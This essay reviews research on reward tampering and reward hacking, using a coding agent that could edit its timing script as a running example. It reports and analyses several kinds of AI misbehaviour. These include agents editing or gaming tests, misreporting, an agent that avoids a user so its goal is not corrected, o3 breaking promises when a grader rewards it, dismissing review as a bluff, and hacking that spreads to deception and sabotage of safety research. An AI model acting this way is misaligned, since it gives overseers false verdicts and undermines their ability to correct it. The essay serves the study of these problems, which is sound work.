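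Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary rewards with approval that the agent pursued one step at a time. An agent trained this way has no reason to cross the room to reach the blocks, but it may tamper if it passes them. Decoupling then reduced tampering to the level of the agent with a protected reward, which had nothing to gain by moving the blocks. With another learning algorithm, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%.

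The detector had reliably recognized tampering in an agent trained without it. When the researchers used the detector to penalize tampering during training, the agent learned to move both blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

These results depended on a very good supervisor. Instead of a human, Uesato and colleagues used a neural network trained with the protected reward. They also consider the assumption about tampering too strong for many real settings. For example, an action might raise only its own score, as when an agent persuades a supervisor that editing timing scripts is good practice.

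Tampering with a pass-fail check also breaks the assumption, because an edited script replaces the verdict instead of adding to it. If tampering turns every answer into a pass and happens a fraction p of the time, the average advantage of honest work shrinks from 1 to 1 − p, which is still positive as long as p is below 1. But if the edit is permanent, every later answer passes and the agent learns nothing more from the results.

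### A later test with language models

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, which wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code to pass them. The model earned one reward for tests that were valid and correct, and another for code that passed them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write very simple tests that poor code could pass. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate, better tests.

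MONA trains each step only on its own reward, so writing easy tests earns the model no extra reward from the coding step. Models trained this way earned less reward but wrote better code. The researchers had prompted the model to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, so the effect on ordinary training is harder to predict.

The method also depends on where the approval comes from. In another task, Farquhar and colleagues judged a model's first step by letting a frozen model finish the task and scoring the result. The model being trained learned to pass forbidden information to the frozen one, and the reward hacking returned. They conclude that the overseer must approve plans based on whether they seem good, without using their actual results.

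That requirement has a drawback. In the timing example, an engineer could approve the plan to load the price list only once, but someone would still have to run the program to establish that it takes under 2 seconds. MONA also doesn't stop a model from hardcoding the expected answers, since the model can do this within the single coding step. Farquhar and colleagues recommend better monitoring for current systems and intend MONA for future agents whose plans people can't reliably evaluate.

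### Keeping up with the agent

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward will remain effective as coding agents improve. The Qwen team wants a verifier, meaning whatever judges an agent's work, to scale to training, closely reflect what people want, and be hard to exploit. Most methods meet only two of these requirements. Tests scale and are fairly hard to exploit, but they cover little of what people want. Language-model judges scale and can cover more of it, but a stronger agent may learn to fool them. Human experts are good at judging what people want and are hard to exploit, but they can't review millions of attempts.

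Agents still found shortcuts after the team hardened the training environments. The team then filtered out tasks with poor instructions or tests and monitored how agents reached their solutions. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the share of tasks that agents passed by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share they passed cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%.

These results are good evidence for updating a checker, but they don't prove that every fixed checker will eventually fail. The argument is strongest for checkers that judge what someone wanted, since a better agent may find more ways to look successful. But a better agent makes a timer on another machine less reliable only if it can now interfere with the timer.

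Whether an agent can reach the checker depends on its abilities as well as on the barrier. A locked file is out of reach if the agent can't gain administrator rights, and a separate machine is out of reach if the agent can't break into it. The Hugging Face incident showed that some agents can break into other companies' systems. *REALab* makes the same point and suggests treating the protection of feedback as a computer security problem. Developers should therefore test each barrier with an attacker at least as capable as the agent, and test it again whenever they switch to a more capable one.

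As long as the barrier holds, the threshold applies to the agent's work again. The agent can't make the checker accept slow programs, so tightening the limit from 2 seconds to 1 rules out slower programs instead of favoring edits to the checker. An agent whose program reliably takes 1.7 seconds can pass a 2-second limit and stop.

The timer would still pass a program that instantly prints yesterday's report. But the company can add a check that compares the report with today's sales, and the agent can't switch that check off.

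## Making the outcome the goal instead of the verdict

In their 2021 paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues don't expect isolation or encryption to protect the checker indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may get around most defenses. They look instead for agents that have nothing to gain by tampering. Such an agent would make premise 1 false, because it would not accept just anything that yields a pass verdict. An agent that wanted a fast sales report, rather than the word "pass", could have full access to the timing script and no reason to edit it.

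### Scoring the future with today's goal

If a standard reinforcement learning agent rewrites its reward function, its later rewards come from the new version, and it values them like any others. Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 2007 while designing agents that could change any part of their own code. His solution was to have the agent predict each plan's outcome and score that outcome with its current reward function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization.

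Let S_t be the state of the world at time t, Θ_t the reward function in force at that time, and R(S_t; Θ_t) the resulting reward. At time k, the two agents maximize different sums:

Standard agent: R(S_{k+1}; Θ_{k+1}) + … + R(S_m; Θ_m)

Current-reward-function agent: R(S_{k+1}; Θ_k) + … + R(S_m; Θ_k)

Every term in the second sum uses Θ_k, which is already fixed when the agent acts. The agent can still change its future reward functions, but they don't appear in the sum.

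Suppose the timing script is the reward function, and the agent considers deleting its check against the time limit. The agent predicts a future in which the program takes 10 seconds and the script always prints "pass". A standard agent scores that future with the edited script and gets a pass. A current-reward-function agent scores it with the script as it is now, which fails a program that takes 10 seconds, so the edit would take a little effort and gain nothing.

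Everitt and colleagues credit several researchers with discussing this method, including Daniel Dewey in 2011. Dewey also described agents that maximize a utility function of their entire history of actions and observations. Because the history includes the command that deleted the comparison, the utility function can give that history a low score even if it ends with the word "pass". If some fixed way of acting reliably does the task, a suitable function exists, since it could reward only that way of acting. But as Everitt and colleagues point out, anyone who could write that function could more easily program the actions directly.

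### Using beliefs instead of readings

Scoring the future with today's script doesn't prevent the agent from slowing the clock, because today's script would accept the false reading of 1 second. In 2012 Bill Hibbard proposed basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. This requires a model-based agent, one that plans with an internal model of its environment. After slowing the clock, such an agent would expect a reading of 1 second but still believe the program takes 10 seconds.

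The choice of goal determines which plans count as successful:

| Plan | Stored verdict | Today's script, applied to predicted readings | Belief about the running time | Belief about the running time and the report's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Load the price list only once | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Delete the comparison | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Slow the clock | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
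| Instantly print yesterday's report | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |

Only the goal in the last column rules out all three bad plans. It rules out yesterday's report because someone thought to require an accurate report. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their designs remove the incentive to tamper but don't solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

With that goal, the threshold limits the agent's work again. Suppose the agent accepts any plan it believes has at least a 95% chance of producing a correct report in under 2 seconds. It can load the price list once, see that the program reliably takes 1.7 seconds, and stop. If the company tightens the limit to 1 second, this program no longer qualifies. The agent still has no more reason to edit the script, because the edit never counted as success. If no program can meet the limit, the agent has no acceptable plan and should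 report failure.

The agent now chooses from the plans it believes are in O, the set of plans that achieve the outcome, instead of from V, the set of plans that get a pass. It may still do harm on the way to a fast report, just as Armstrong's satisficer could make cream cheese before pressing its button.

### What can still go wrong

An agent that scores the future with its present goal may resist corrections to that goal. Everitt and colleagues show this in a version of their grid world where the reward function mistakenly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, and visiting the user corrects the mistake. An agent that foresees how the correction would change its later behavior avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. They also describe an agent that plans as if its present goal would control all its future actions. This agent has no reason to avoid the user, so it gets corrected and collects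 diamonds. A company that might need to fix a bug in its agent's goal would want the second design, although the first is better at protecting a correct goal from accidents.

Both designs assume that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. That assumption can fail when people read the verdict. Suppose the company gives extra server time to any project that passes, and the extra time would make the sales report faster. An agent that cares only about the report's speed then has a reason to edit the script, because a false pass would get it the extra server time.

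Basing rewards on the agent's beliefs also has problems. The reward function has to interpret the agent's internal model correctly, even if further training changes that model. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, one model represents 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a later model represents it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function designed for the first model would encourage the opposite behavior in the second. The agent's beliefs can also be wrong. If another program has slowed the clock without the agent's knowledge, the agent may believe that a slow report is fast.

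Designers who aren't sure what outcome to specify could have the agent learn it. In one approach, the agent treats what people tell it as evidence about an intended goal that it can't observe directly. In the grid world, this agent visits the user first to find out what to collect. For a coding agent, the timing script would be evidence that someone wants the report in under 2 seconds, and editing that evidence wouldn't change what they want. But the designers have to specify how the evidence relates to people's wishes, and a mistake in that specification could lead the agent to ignore a genuine correction. Everitt and colleagues also warn that an agent with a strong incentive to gather information might forcefully interrogate the user.

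These designs assume that someone can choose the agent's goal. Developers can describe an outcome to a language model, but they can't directly install it as the model's goal. They reward the model for passing the check and then have to find out what it learned.

### Do trained agents want reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that the usual training methods, which adjust a model to make rewarded behavior more likely, generally won't produce a reward optimizer. This would apply to a model that earns reward for passing tests. Turner defines a reward optimizer as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers reward without the completed task to the completed task without reward.

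Turner's example is an AI that puts away trash while a person presses a reward button. Each press strengthens the computations that led to the reward, such as those for recognizing and picking up trash. The AI may later learn what the button does, but training has not reinforced thoughts about the button, so it has no particular desire to press it. If it cares about putting trash away, it may even want to avoid pressing the button, because it can foresee that rewarding itself for pressing buttons would turn it into an agent that no longer cares about trash.

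Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward doesn't necessarily produce agents that care only about reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward, such as trash ending up in the can. Similarly, evolution selected animals for passing on their genes, but it didn't produce animals that care only about that. Theorems show that some learning methods eventually find the behavior with the highest reward, but Turner argues that the theorems' conditions don't hold for real agents, which can't try everything.

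In the comments, Paul Christiano argued that an agent that understands the world well will tend to do better in training by picking the actions it expects to earn reward than by trying to complete the task, so training should come to favor the reward-focused agent. Steven Byrnes replied that reward and task completion may go together in the agent's early experience, so it could come to want either or both. If it wants to complete the task and understands its situation, it might then avoid experiences that would change what it wants.

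Lukas Finnveden thought this was plausible if reward and the intended task differ only when the agent takes control of the reward. It seems less plausible if they often differ slightly, as they do with human ratings, because an agent that thinks about reward can then almost always get a little more of it.

Finnveden's point is especially relevant to coding agents. If the tests are good and the agent can't change them, an agent that wants working code and one that wants a pass can earn the same reward. If the agent can edit the tests and the task is too hard to solve, only an agent willing to edit them passes. Turner acknowledges that an AI that happens to press the button early in training would become more likely to press it again, and suggests keeping the button out of the AI's reach until it can foresee the effects of pressing it. But a coding agent may find editable tests in its folder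 on its first attempt.

Turner also had not analyzed reinforcement learning that starts from a language model. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it may have thoughts about them that reinforcement learning can strengthen. *Physics of RL*, a post about when reward-seeking emerges, says that a model could in principle earn high reward from a memorized table of good actions, without any concept of reward, but that reasoning about how to get reward has emerged in practice.

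For premise 1, it is enough that the agent will accept a pass obtained by tampering. A model could do this because it wants the verdict or because training has given it a habit of editing tests. These possibilities lead to different predictions:

| What the model has learned | The grader and the user want different things | The checker is editable in an unfamiliar way |
|---|---|---|
| To pursue the outcome | It follows the user | It leaves the checker alone |
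| To pursue the verdict | It follows the grader | It looks for a way to use the opening |
| A habit of editing tests | What the grader wants makes little difference | It may not notice the opening |

### Telling o3 not to cheat

In METR's prompt tests from June 2025, described earlier, o3 cheated at least as often when asked not to cheat or to use only intended methods. Two other prompts that Rogero reproduces lowered the rate only from 80% to 70%. One asked the model not to reward hack. The other said that researchers would use its code to train models for fighting Alzheimer's disease and asked it to avoid shortcuts so that they could adopt its methods. If the model had cheated because it misunderstood the task, clearer requests should have helped more.

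The Alzheimer's prompt is the most informative because it gives the model a reason to care about the outcome. An agent that reliably pursued what the user wanted should have changed its behavior much more than o3 did. But we can't tell from the test whether o3 was pursuing a high score or following a habit, since either could lead it to ignore the request.

### Changing what a model believes about the grader

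To separate these explanations, researchers can change what a model believes the grader rewards and see whether its behavior changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), using versions of o3 saved at four points during reinforcement learning, before safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite, while the other copy's documents reversed these preferences.

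Let R(G_f, D_¬f) be how often a copy uses style f after reading that the grader prefers f and another party prefers the opposite, and R(G_¬f, D_f) how often it does so after reading the reverse. The gap is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f)

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. The reversal matters because a model that only learned about the grader's taste might assume users share it. The researchers tested the method on models they had trained to please a particular party. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each model favored, but on other tasks it was less reliable for the user-pleasing model.

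On average across 14 coding evaluations, o3 increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks but weaker and less certain on more realistic programming exercises.

Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences.

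| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's choice depended heavily on what it thought the grader rewarded, since an ordinary habit of breaking promises wouldn't produce a 78-point gap. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

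The researchers also applied the method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained with rewards for passing coding tests. Both had learned to pass by modifying the test files. On coding style, the average gap in favor of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so a narrow habit can't easily explain the increase for gpt-oss-120b. Kimi's smaller increase suggests that a model can learn to edit tests without becoming very responsive to graders in general. However, the documents described OpenAI's grader and leadership, which may have affected Kimi less because it comes from another company.

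*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the project, notes that reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. A model may routinely skip difficult tests without thinking about reward, and a model that cares about reward may behave well when good work earns it.

The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks, and they describe versions that users never received. The method also depends on models absorbing invented facts without otherwise changing their behavior. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* compared the early and late versions with the released o3 in a small experiment. Each model had to choose a number, and a hint about the grading conflicted with its instructions. The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or the released model, sometimes even after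 a warning that this would be misaligned or that people would review its reasoning. In some cases, it concluded that the threat of review was a bluff.

The lower rate in the released model is consistent with safety training reducing reward-seeking. It doesn't establish whether that training changed the model's goals or taught it when not to act on them.

### Reasoning training and specification gaming

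Other evidence links reinforcement learning to cheating across several models. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) studied specification gaming, another name for reward hacking, in four pairs of models. Developers made the second model in each pair by training the first one further. To improve its reasoning, that training included reinforcement learning in which the model was rewarded for correct answers to problems.

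In all four pairs, the model with more reasoning training gamed its task more often, with relative increases from 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in coding environments and 43% in the others. This evidence is more direct than the earlier DeepSeek comparison because one model in each pair was a further-trained version of the other, though one pair also received another kind of training.

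In most of the eight environments, the model could exploit a weak check but not edit it. In a data-entry task, for example, the description of one item was missing, and a model could pass by making up an answer in the right format. The customer-service environment came closer to tampering, because the model could bias its ratings without changing the rating system. It was supposed to give each customer a link for rating its work, but it could withhold the link from angry customers.

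Some of the increase may have occurred because training made models better at finding exploits, not more willing to use them. The models without reasoning training sometimes couldn't get far enough in the data-entry task to cheat. But the increase also appeared in most of the simpler environments, where cheating took little skill. Giving models a way to give up, or telling them not to exploit a particular feature of the environment, reduced specification gaming substantially but didn't eliminate it.

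### When learning to hack affects other behavior

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that a habit of editing tests may not stay within coding tasks. By Rogero's account of the study, learning to reward hack greatly increased other misconduct, including deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks.

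This result is hard to explain if the models' only goal was to pass, because sabotaging safety research doesn't help with a coding test. One explanation is that rewarding a model for cheating teaches it something broader about what kind of assistant it is, and it then behaves like that assistant in other situations.

In the same study, inoculation prompting reduced the problem. This means telling the model during training that reward hacking is acceptable. The model still hacks the tests and earns reward for it, but because it is now following instructions, it is less likely to learn that it is a disobedient or deceptive assistant. Developers then use the model without that instruction. Rogero calls this one of the more successful remedies but adds that researchers don't fully understand why it works.

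A model trained with inoculation can still show the unwanted behavior under certain conditions. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on a small set of answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary data. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of tests that used the formatting from those answers. The researchers then trained it with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten attempts, this suppressed the behavior in tests without the prompt. When they put the prompt back, the model identified as Hitler almost every time. Telling it never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the behavior back in many cases.

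Reinforcement learning differs from that experiment because the model learns from its own answers, often with written reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues partly reproduced this by training GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers that it had produced itself. With the original inoculation prompt restored, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Prompts that only resembled the original no longer had an effect. Adding written reasoning to the training data also helped, but neither change reliably removed the problem. The experiments used small datasets rather than full-scale reinforcement learning, so the rates may not carry over to Anthropic's models.

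Later work has found similar gaps. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a version that links unwanted behavior to an invented word. All three test prompts containing the word increased misalignment, and prompts that used English synonyms instead often did too. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts brought back more of the suppressed behavior when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced. This similarity predicted the prompts' effect better than similarity in wording did, so developers may have trouble recognizing risky prompts by reading them.

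These gaps could matter for coding agents because their ordinary work resembles the tasks on which they learned to hack. A folder with a program, some tests and a request to make them pass might itself cue them to hack, so a model that behaves well in conversation could still tamper when it returns to coding. None of these experiments tested that possibility with an editable timing script.

### Verdict, outcome or neither

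The evidence doesn't support a single answer for all models. The late version of o3 behaved partly as if it was pursuing the grader's approval, since changing its beliefs about the grader changed its behavior so much. This counts against a strong reading of Turner's claim, at least for short tasks and before safety training. But it doesn't show that reward was the model's main goal, because the experiment compared the grader with only a few other parties and didn't test reward against everything else the model might value.

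Other behavior looks more like a learned habit. Kimi K2.5 began editing tests even though its response to graders increased only modestly, and the models that Hu and colleagues trained tended to repeat one simple kind of tampering. Models also often do what the user wants. GPT-5 almost stopped cheating on impossible programming puzzles when Zhong and colleagues clearly told it to stop and report flawed tests, and most models in the Reward Hacking Benchmark usually did the work honestly. The same model may pursue the outcome on one task and accept a false pass on another.

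Premise 1 is therefore true of some models in some situations, but ordinary test results are a poor way to tell which ones. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model whose goal is the grader's approval behaves the same as one whose goal is what its developers intended whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. If the company locks the timing script, both models can pass by speeding up the sales report. To learn whether its agent's goal is a fast report, the company would have to see what the agent does when a slow report could also pass.
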